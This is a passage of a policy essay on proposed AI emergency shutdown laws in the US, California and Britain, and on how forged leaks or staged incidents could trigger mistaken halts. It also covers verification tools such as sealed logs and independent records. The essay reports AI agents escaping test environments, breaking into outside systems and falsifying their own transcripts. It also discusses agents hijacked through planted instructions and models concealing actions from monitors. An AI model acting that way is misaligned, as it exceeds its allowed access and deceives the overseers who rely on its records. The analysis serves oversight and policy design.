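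Waymo's case suggests that governments can act more narrowly when a system has separable parts. California banned the cars only from the roads where the problems had occurred, and Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Regulators could do something similar with a model if its operator could switch off one ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and keep the rest available. In June, though, Anthropic couldn't separate even foreign users from American ones.

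## What draft shutdown laws require before an order

Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament, and advisers to California's governor, have proposed powers designed for AI emergencies, unlike the export rules behind the June order. None of these proposals is law as of early December 2026, so nobody has ordered a halt under one. Their wording shows directly what an official would have to establish before ordering a halt, but how officials would handle a forgery can only be inferred.

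### A forged leak under the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill in the House on July 23. It was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will have more influence by then, because he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January.

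The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in may therefore explain when the sponsors introduced the bill, but not how they worded this draft.

Suppose the forged logs from the earlier example reach Washington and appear to show that a commercial model has copied itself to outside servers. The bill applies only to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Those limits would do little to stop a forger, who would choose a widely used model anyway.

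The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), must then determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. Consultation could expose the forgery, for example if the intelligence agencies recognised it as the work of a foreign influence operation. But if all three offices had seen only the same leak, their agreement would add no evidence.

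The bill sets no standard of proof for this finding, so the Secretary would not have to think the incident more likely than not. It lets the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony but does not require the Secretary to do so, or even to hear from the company, before ordering a halt. The Secretary could therefore act on the leak alone, without first demanding the original logs.

The requirement that an incident "has occurred" offers some protection. A warning that a model might soon escape would not be enough, so a forger would have to claim that an incident had already happened, and investigators could look for the records it should have left.

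### How easily someone could fake each ground

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident, and only one of them requires anyone to have suffered harm.

| Ground | Harm required? | What could expose a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | Death records, audited losses, evidence of another cause |
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system | No | Records of who gave the instruction and what followed |
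| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Separate records of the same activity |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No | Network traffic, access records, the instructions the system received |

Ten deaths would be very hard to invent, because reporters would look for the victims. But a forger could wait for a real disaster, such as a power failure at a hospital, and plant evidence that a model caused it. The damage figure is easier to inflate. The estimated cost of the Indian bomb hoaxes, for instance, included flights that were probably barely disrupted.

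The wording on interference with a shutdown doesn't specify who must interfere. An employee who secretly blocked a shutdown command could therefore create a covered incident even if the model did nothing wrong. This would be harder for an outsider, because someone with authority must first have given the command.

Concealment is probably the hardest accusation to disprove. If the company finds nothing suspicious in its logs, the model may have hidden nothing or may have hidden its tracks, and there is no reliable way to establish an AI system's "intention". Models do sometimes hide things. OpenAI's agents falsified entries in some of their own transcripts during an evaluation, and similar behaviour in ordinary use would fit the definition. Somebody could present a genuine but trivial example as an emergency. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the bill, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL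 TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", but the concealment ground has no such requirement.

The forged leak would most naturally fall under loss of control. One of the bill's examples is a system that gains unauthorised access to its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A system would need that access to copy itself elsewhere.

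The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A forger can avoid this exclusion by claiming that the event took place in ordinary use, while a real emergency that begins in a test might fall outside the law. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, argues that the exclusion leaves out the incidents that alarmed lawmakers. It may not cover those incidents, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. Still, the exclusion seems more likely to cause a missed emergency than to prevent a false alarm.

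### Whether a hijacked model would count

The definition of loss of control depends on whether the developer or operator intended the model's goal, not on how the model acquired it. If an outsider hid instructions in a web page and a company's AI agent followed them, that would be a loss-of-control scenario on a plain reading, because the agent would be pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

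The bill is less clear about a stolen copy of a model. It doesn't define "operator", so a thief who runs the copy could arguably be its operator, and the thief intends what the copy does. A court would have to decide whether the copy's goal counts as unintended when the developer rejects it but the operator does not.

Covering hijacked models makes sense for public safety, since they can do as much harm as a model that goes wrong on its own. It also lets the Secretary act before anyone knows who is to blame. But if an attacker staged such an incident, the legal ground for an order would exist even if investigators correctly concluded that a person was behind it.

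The best protection in that case is the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, which might be enough to stop a hijacker. Proportionality helps less against the forged leak, because it ties the order to the seriousness of the supposed incident, which the forger chooses. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to issue a more limited order when the evidence is weak.

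The bill also does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm to users before each order. CISA must consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when it writes the general rules on what shutdown capabilities companies must have. Those rules could allow smaller halts, because CISA must also consider requiring ways to slow a system, disable one of its abilities or move users to an earlier version.

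### How long a mistaken order could last

If the Secretary issued the order at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. Even if it asked within minutes, the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days from the request to answer, so the deadline would fall between Saturday and the following Monday. If the Secretary hadn't answered by then, the law would treat the request as refused.

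A mistaken order could therefore last five to seven days before the company even received a formal answer. The Secretary could withdraw it much sooner if the company quickly proved that the logs were false. But the order has no expiry date, so it would continue until the Secretary or a court ended it.

The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. Federal courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, though judges might hesitate to do so when the government alleges that an AI system has escaped. The bill sets no deadline for the court.

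Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally ask whether it was reasonable on the evidence the agency had. An order based on a convincing forgery might pass that test. The petition to the Secretary is therefore useful even if it fails, because it puts the company's evidence on the record, and a refusal that ignored this evidence would be harder to defend in court.

The company might have to write its petition without knowing the evidence against it. The bill requires the Secretary to report the finding to Congress, with no deadline, but not to show the company the leaked logs. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when the government's letter gave no specifics. The company would at least know where to look if the accusation were that a model copied itself, but not if it were a vague claim that a model concealed something.

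These delays affect whether an attack is worthwhile. Using the earlier figures, an attempt with a 40% chance of causing a seven-day halt would have an expected loss of $0.3 billion. If the halt would last 18 days, as it did in June, the attempt would have an expected gain of $0.8 billion. The attacker could therefore expect to profit if the model stayed offline while disputes went to court, but not if the Secretary dealt with petitions promptly.

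A company sure of its innocence could defy the order and face penalties of up to $20 million a day. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year, the maximum penalty is almost 15 times what it earns from the system each day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year would lose less from the penalty than from the shutdown. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would want to be seen ignoring a warning about their own AI.

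The bill does protect some of the evidence needed to correct a mistake. The company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records the system automatically produces about its own operation. CISA must then audit whether the company obeyed the order, which can include an on-site inspection. Inspectors might notice that the incident never happened, but the bill doesn't require them to check.

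### California's recommendations

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their models. He revived the idea in a September order, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would require companies to develop verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

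The announcement doesn't define an emergency or specify who would declare one, what evidence they would need or how a company could appeal. Those details will probably matter more than the power itself. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature would have to settle them.

California already has a way to receive alarms about AI. A 2025 law requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The federal bill also sets a 15-day limit but has no faster deadline for urgent cases.

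These deadlines affect how officials should interpret a company's silence. If a leak alleges an incident yesterday, the lack of a report is weak evidence against the leak under a 15-day rule, because an honest company might still be investigating. After 24 hours without a report of imminent danger, officials have slightly more reason to doubt the leak. But the company may not have noticed the incident, as OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face attack for a week.

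Members of the public can report incidents to the same California office, which helps genuine witnesses but also lets a forger send false reports directly to the state. Such a report can't currently lead to a shutdown order. If the state gains the power to issue one, it will need a way to distinguish reports it has checked from those it hasn't.

California's plans for outside oversight could help with that. The recommendations call for independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a law Newsom recently signed creates a framework for the organisations that would do this testing. Assessors who already knew a company's systems could examine a suspicious log faster than officials seeing such records for the first time.

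### Other bills in Congress

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, could limit what California does. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan proposed a different version in November that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but that no bill text had followed.

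If the original version passed, California might not be able to expand the reporting and audits that would help it check an alarm. The report's description of the bill doesn't list emergency shutdowns among the areas covered, so the state could conceivably end up with the power to halt a model but less information for deciding whether to use it. Lieu wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

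### The power Britain rejected

The British proposal was an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the campaign group ControlAI says it worked on the amendment with the Labour MP Alex Sobel and that it had more than ten supporters from several parties. The amendment came before the House of Commons in a debate on June 16, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

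Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed letting ministers make regulations that give themselves the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. A minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk.

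This test is clearer than the American one, but a convincing forgery could provide reasonable grounds. The forged leak alone probably would not, because the minister must also believe that important computer systems have been compromised, and the organisations that run those systems can check. A reasonable likelihood of catastrophe is enough, even if none has happened.

A staged incident would meet the British test more easily than a forged log would. Under the test, an AI system could contribute through "autonomous or non-autonomous means", which includes a person using it as a tool. A hostile state could use a model hosted in Britain to help break into a British power company, and that real attack might justify shutting down the model or even the data centre, whether or not anyone believed the model had escaped.

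Restarting could be slow because the amendment would require data centres to report on the incident and take measures against a recurrence before resuming operations. After a hoax, the operator might have to meet these requirements even though no incident had occurred. A sensible regulator could accept better checks on incoming warnings as the preventive measure, but the text doesn't provide for that.

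In other respects the amendment is better designed for correcting mistakes than the American bill. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown within seven days. If officials used their enforcement powers to close premises or switch systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements and award compensation. The government would have more reason to check first if it might have to pay for a mistaken halt. But this remedy applies only to the enforcement powers, so a company that obeyed the original direction would have to rely on ordinary court challenges.

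The amendment also calls for secure channels between the minister and data centres, and for regular exercises. These would help an operator recognise a fake order, but they would not protect against a genuine order based on fake evidence.

On September 11 the British government announced that it opposed the idea of an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office told reporters that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026). *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026) relays the BBC's account of the reasoning, that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable for similar reasons, according to *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*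 (Monitor, 2026). That article's headline attributes the rejection to Parliament, but Parliament had not yet voted.

In these accounts, the government objected that a halt would not work and did not mention false alarms. But its argument also applies to false alarms. If a national shutdown averts only a small part of the danger, officials need stronger evidence to justify it, while British users still bear the full harm of a shutdown caused by a hoax.

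The government has since proposed its own amendment, dated October 19, to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. However, a power to inspect would let officials compare a suspicious log with the original if the foreign company cooperated.

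| Proposal | Status | What officials must establish | How a company can challenge an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | That a covered incident has occurred, with no stated standard of proof | Petition within 48 hours, federal court within 60 days |
| California's recommendations | Not yet law | An emergency, undefined in the announcement | Not specified in the announcement |
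| British amendment | Opposed by the government | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk | High Court, if officials use enforcement powers |

### How much discretion officials should have

Supporters of these powers argue that a government may have to act before it knows exactly what has gone wrong. In a statement on his office's website, Ted Lieu says he wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. California's governor points to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

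The earlier calculation, with its 6.7% threshold, partly supports their argument. A law that made the Secretary wait until an incident was more likely than not would forbid many halts that are worth ordering. A precise list of triggers is also hard to write for systems whose abilities change every few months, and forgers can learn exactly what to fake from a published list.

Critics object to both the shutdown switch and the discretion to use it. CyberScoop's article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The article argues that a mandatory shutdown capability would also give attackers a weakness to exploit, and would discourage foreign governments from using American AI.

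The comparison is weaker than it looks because AI companies can already switch off the models they host, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The bill mainly adds a right for the government to demand a shutdown, and anyone trying to induce one would exploit that right. The article's other complaint, that CISA would have too much freedom to decide what counts as a danger, is therefore more relevant here. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also warn that lawmakers have left it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a concern for customers, since businesses that depend on a model would have to keep working without it.

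A low standard of proof is easier to defend for a short halt than for one with no end date. Congress could still let the Secretary act quickly but make each order lapse after a few days unless CISA had examined the company's records and found better evidence. A real emergency might outlast the deadline while the evidence was still unclear, so Congress would also need to let the Secretary renew the order and require an explanation for each renewal.

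The bill says the Secretary "may" order a halt, which leaves the Secretary free to refuse, but refusing might be hard. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Such opinions would add to the pressure on a Secretary who already expected more blame for missing an emergency than for ordering an unnecessary halt.

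## Checking an alarm without losing the time to act

Officials under pressure to order a halt can still ask for evidence, provided it reaches them in time. Researchers have directly tested some ways of checking an AI system's records. The other safeguards are supported only by analogy, mainly with nuclear warning, because no forged AI emergency is publicly known that could be used to test them. This section again uses the example of the forged leak that appears to show a commercial model copying itself to outside servers.

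### Signed logs

The easiest check is to compare the leaked log with the company's original. This works best if the company's software seals each entry as it writes it, by computing a short code from the entry, the previous code and a secret key. Anyone who changes, removes or reorders an entry without knowing the key breaks the chain of codes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering, including forged codes, on ten-entry logs, and a check of the codes detected all 500 attempts.

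An outsider who invents a log therefore can't give it valid codes. A screenshot has no codes to test, so if that is all that leaked, investigators have to look for the same entries in the sealed original. The search takes seconds. Most of the delay comes from reaching someone at the company who can find the right file.

A seal shows only that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, altered a programming agent's harness, the code that runs the agent and records its actions, so that it wrote false records from the start. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The seal was valid on all 28 false records. Someone who stole the key could also put a valid seal on a forged log.

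A company accused of hiding an AI's escape will find the accusation hard to disprove, even if its logs carry a valid seal. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if the accused party writes all the records, no seal on them can establish that they are complete. Zhao gives the example of an agent whose sealed log lists three emails when the mail server delivered four.

Many systems lack even this much protection. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that most agents keep simple log files that a malicious tool can overwrite. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Zhao objects that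 the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### A second record that the company does not write

Dai and colleagues first asked AI models and people to spot alterations by reading the harness's record alone. They also kept a separate record of the messages between the harness and the model. A program then compared the two records to find anything that appeared in only one.

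| Who or what checked | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of people, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Comparison with the second record | 97% | 0% |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, which makes the gap approximate but doesn't explain its size. Gemini caught most alterations only by also flagging two in five honest records. The runs were short programming tasks. Nobody tampered with the second record, so an intruder who could change both might still escape notice.

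American nuclear warning relies on the same principle, which officers call dual phenomenology. They look for confirmation from two types of sensor that depend on different physical effects before they treat a report as a missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radar can later detect the missile itself.

On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers, and screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The screens matched because their data came from the same source. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned within minutes that none had detected an attack.

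For the forged leak, the network operator's traffic records could serve the same purpose as the radar. Checking them for the alleged transfer could take minutes if the company, the operator and the authority had arranged access in advance, but days if lawyers had to negotiate it first.

Measurements taken outside the machines would be harder to forge. Barnett and colleagues suggest using them to work out what a data centre's chips are doing. For example, a remote forger would struggle to alter an on-site electricity meter. But one extra copy of a model might use too little power to stand out, so this check suits a claim about a huge unauthorised training run better than one about a small transfer.

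The analogy with nuclear warning is weakest here. Someone trying to fool both a satellite and a radar would probably have to launch something, but most evidence about AI is data, which a skilled intruder can change without building or moving anything.

Independent records also can't reveal that an incident was staged, because the event they record did take place. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm by AI agents, describes attackers who steer an agent through the material it reads, without touching the computer it runs on. The company's log and the network records would both show the agent doing the damage, so investigators would also need to know what it had read beforehand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log the influence of such material, along with the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected.

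That work may take days and still be inconclusive. *HANSARD* therefore calls for graded findings about responsibility. An authority that orders halts could use such a finding to decide how long a halt should last, even if investigators were only fairly confident that a person had provoked the agent.

### Witnesses inside the company

Outside assessors already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In an emergency they could check the original logs, and they would have less reason than the company to deny a real incident. Barnett and colleagues proposed making such teams compulsory, like the compliance monitors who work inside some financial firms, but thought doing so would take significant effort.

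An assessor on site might recognise an invented log within minutes. It is harder to detect that the company's own log is false, because an assessor who sees only that log is in the same position as the human readers who missed most of the alterations. The assessor would be much more reliable if they could compare the log with a second record kept by an outside party.

Assessors also need permission to speak immediately. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face break-in. That works for a report, but in an emergency the assessor would need to call the halting authority without asking the company first.

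A staged incident could still deceive the assessors, as could anything outside the systems they are allowed to inspect. Forgers might also target the assessors, whose warnings officials would probably trust as readily as they trusted Amazon's in June.

### A call between governments

Beijing could call Washington to check a report that an American company has lost control of a model, which might expose a forgery. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the AI channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to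 ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A call between the two governments would take minutes if both staffed the line around the clock. It would quickly expose a forged message that claimed to come from the other government. A forged leak about a private company would take longer to check, because the government receiving the call would first have to find out what had happened.

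Deciding whether to believe the answer is harder, since a government that fears sabotage has a reason to deny a real loss of control. Traffic records sent with the denial would make it more credible. A government could also send a false alert through the channel to make its rival stop a model, although the rival might then distrust its later warnings.

The published plans don't resolve any of this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Without them, it predicts that the leaders' agreement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

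### Acting before anyone is sure

A halting authority can restrict a model during the checks without switching it off entirely. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, say that before a full shutdown a company can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove an ability or forbid certain uses. These measures work only while the company controls access, so they would not help with a model that anyone can download.

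In one invented case, people use agents built on a commercial model to destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets. The model's provider limits most customers' hourly requests but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it has approved in advance. This slows the agents while the essential customers keep working.

The right first step depends on the alleged danger. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a company might stop a malicious customer by blocking an internet address, while an escaped agent could require several broader measures at once. A forger would therefore gain more by alleging an escape. But even for a system working against its overseers, Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response ranges from closer monitoring and isolation to disrupting a single data centre. In the forged leak, the company could block outgoing transfers from the servers named in the log and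 let customers keep using the model.

Isolation reduces what an attacker gains from each day of a halt, and an automatic expiry shortens the halt. A provisional halt might end after six hours unless an official renewed it and recorded the new evidence that justified the renewal. If service resumed only when an official ordered it, a model might stay offline simply because nobody wanted to be blamed for switching it back on. With an automatic expiry, an official would instead have to take responsibility for continuing the halt.

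Backups reduce the harm to users during the halt. A hospital might switch to an older model from the same company or to another supplier's model. The older model may be quicker to connect, but officials might suspect it has the same fault. The other supplier's model avoids that problem but may behave differently, so the hospital would have to test it beforehand. Gruetzemacher expects preparations like these to make leaders more willing to order a necessary shutdown.

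A rapid review limits the damage from a mistaken halt. Within a day or two, people who did not order the halt and have the power to restore service should re-examine the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a further review after each incident so that companies can improve their plans. After a hoax, such a review could trace how the forgery reached officials, which would make that route harder to reuse and might identify the forger.

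Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed the design of a suitable emergency plan as an open question for both AI companies and governments. Rehearsals could help answer it by giving officials a mix of real and forged alarms and timing their decisions. Organisers would need to keep realistic fake logs out of the systems that carry real alerts, because the false attack in the 1979 alarm was itself training material.

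### One alarm, from the first minute to the second day

This worked example, again with illustrative figures, shows how these measures fit together. As in the earlier calculation, a convincing sign has a 4.3% chance of being real when it arrives, a full halt costs $20 billion and an unchecked emergency costs $300 billion. The damage grows by $20 billion an hour in a fast emergency and $1 billion an hour in a slow one.

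The company can isolate the named servers almost at once, at little cost. Suppose that this halves both the total damage and the rate at which it grows. Suppose also that a provisional halt costs $0.2 billion an hour and prevents nine-tenths of the remaining growth. It is then worthwhile during the checks if

p × 0.9 × G > 0.2,

where p is the probability that the emergency is real and G is the remaining hourly growth in billions of dollars. In the fast emergency G is 10, so a 2.2% chance is enough. In the slow one G is 0.5, and the authority needs a 44% chance.

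The company takes 30 minutes to compare the leak with its sealed log, and the network operator takes four hours to produce its traffic records. The log would match a real leak 95% of the time and a false sign 20% of the time. The traffic records would show a suitable transfer in 95% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms.

| Time | Evidence | Chance of a real emergency | Action if the danger is fast | Action if the danger is slow |
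|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The leak arrives | 4.3% | Isolate the servers and start a provisional halt | Isolate the servers |
| 30 minutes | The company's log does not match | 0.3% | End the halt but keep the servers isolated | Keep the servers isolated |
| 30 minutes | The company's log matches | 18% | Continue the halt | Keep the servers isolated |
| 4 hours | The log matches, but there was no transfer | 1.1% | End the halt | Leave the model running |
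| 4 hours | The log matches, and there was a transfer | 80% | Renew the halt | Halt the model |

In the slow emergency, waiting four hours allows at most $2 billion of further damage, so there is time to check before cutting off customers. In the fast emergency, a provisional halt would reduce the damage during the same wait from $40 billion to $4 billion.

By the second day, investigators may have examined the server that received the transfer. Suppose they find a working copy of the model and evidence that somebody copied it through a contractor's account. The account alone doesn't prove that the contractor did it, as Zhao's example of a shared email account shows. But officials can restore the public service before they know who did it, because the danger comes from the copy, and keeping hospitals and banks offline wouldn't stop it. If the records showed that the model had arranged the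 transfer by itself, the halt should continue until the company could prevent a repeat.

Of every 100 forged leaks, about 80 would fail the first check, 19 would fail the second and one would pass both. Even if that one caused a 20-day halt worth $5 billion to the attacker, the average forgery would return only about $60 million, far less than the $400 million it cost to prepare in the earlier example.

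A staged incident would usually pass both checks, because the transfer would be real. But if the authority restored service after two days, the attacker's gain would fall from $5 billion to about $0.5 billion. Staging an incident would also cost more than forging a log, and the attacker would still risk punishment.

A fast-moving danger justifies an immediate halt, so anyone faking an incident has a reason to claim that the danger is moving fast. The authority can partly counter this by asking for evidence of damage. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to verify than lesser ones, presumably because they leave more traces. But he also describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. A halt would be unusually effective then, but there may be little damage to see, so an official who always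 waited for visible damage would miss that chance.

### When checking becomes a way to stall

Every check relies on evidence from somebody who may not want a halt. A company that expects to lose billions from a halt could say that its logs are incomplete, send the wrong files or argue about confidentiality. A saboteur who wanted a real emergency to continue could make the network operator's records unavailable. If the law required both the company's logs and the operator's records before a halt, either the company or the saboteur could block it.

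This is a serious objection because records sometimes disappear without bad intent. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a log went missing when a company moved its storage, and the auditor cannot reach a verdict without it. An official could not immediately tell such an accident from obstruction.

The best reply is to start a small halt on weak evidence, then use the checks to decide how far to extend it and how long to keep it in place. OpenAI's internal 30-minute rule already works roughly this way. Under this approach, a company that stalls prolongs the interruption to its own service, so it has a strong reason to find the logs quickly.

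The reply creates an opportunity for the opposite kind of attacker. Someone who wants the model offline could forge a leak and then disrupt the traffic records so that nobody could refute it. Putting an expiry date on the halt limits this attack, but it also lets an obstructive company wait until the halt ends.

The rules could deal with both by treating missing evidence differently depending on who controls it. If the company withholds its own records, the halt could continue. If an outside party's records are missing, the halt could still expire unless other evidence supports the alarm. An attacker could try to prolong the halt by destroying the company's records, so the company should be able to give inspectors direct access to its systems instead.

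The approach works only if the first halt is small. An official who fears blame might call a worldwide withdrawal "provisional" and renew it every six hours without new evidence. A separate reviewer should therefore approve any renewal after the first.

### Where even a short stop does harm

Half an hour without an AI model would inconvenience an office, but it could cause deaths if an ambulance control room used the model to send out crews, or let an intruder into a network that relied on the model to block attacks. In those places, checks made after the halt has started may be too late to prevent the harm.

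Suppose a provisional halt costs $2 billion an hour instead of $0.2 billion because it interrupts such services. In the fast emergency, the authority would then need a 22% chance that the danger was real to justify a halt. The leak would not raise the probability that high, even after the company's log had matched it. The authority would have to wait four hours for the traffic records, during which a real emergency could do up to $40 billion of damage. The reply fails under those conditions because no halt would be cheap enough to order on weak evidence.

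The disruption can also outlast the halt. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some airlines needed days to recover. The failure involved no deception or order to halt, but it suggests that officials should include the time customers need to restart when they estimate the disruption from a short halt.

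Exempting essential services is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't suit every alarm. In the case O'Brien and colleagues describe, the danger came from people misusing the model, so trusted energy companies could safely keep it. If the alarm is that the model itself is out of control, a power company's network is one of the worst places to leave it running, and a tested backup is the better choice. If backups cut the cost of the halt back to $0.2 billion an hour, a 2.2% chance of a real emergency would again be enough to justify it.

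Some users, such as a military headquarters during an attack, may be unable to accept any interruption. They could run a copy of the model on their own computers, which would keep working if a forged alarm forced the company hosting the public version to shut it down. But if the danger were real and the headquarters' copy had the same fault, nobody outside the headquarters could switch it off.
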